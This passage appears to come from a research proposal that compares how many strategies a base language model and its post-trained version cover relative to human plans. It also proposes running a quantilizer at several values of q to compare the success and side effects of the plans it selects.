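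The researchers would then sample a base model and its post-trained version, starting with 1,000 plans from each to match half of the human plans and increasing to about 30,000. If a strategy never appears in 30,000 independent draws, the researchers can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.01% per draw. The judges couldn't read that many plans, so a program would have to search for likely matches for them to review. The researchers could also describe a missing strategy to the model and ask for a full plan, to test whether the model can produce it at all. If it can, prompts might recover the strategy. Otherwise, the strategy will have to come from another source.

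Finally, the researchers could run a quantilizer on each source at several values of q and compare the success and side effects of the plans it picks. A model with low coverage might still do as well as people if its common plans are nearly as good as the best human ones.
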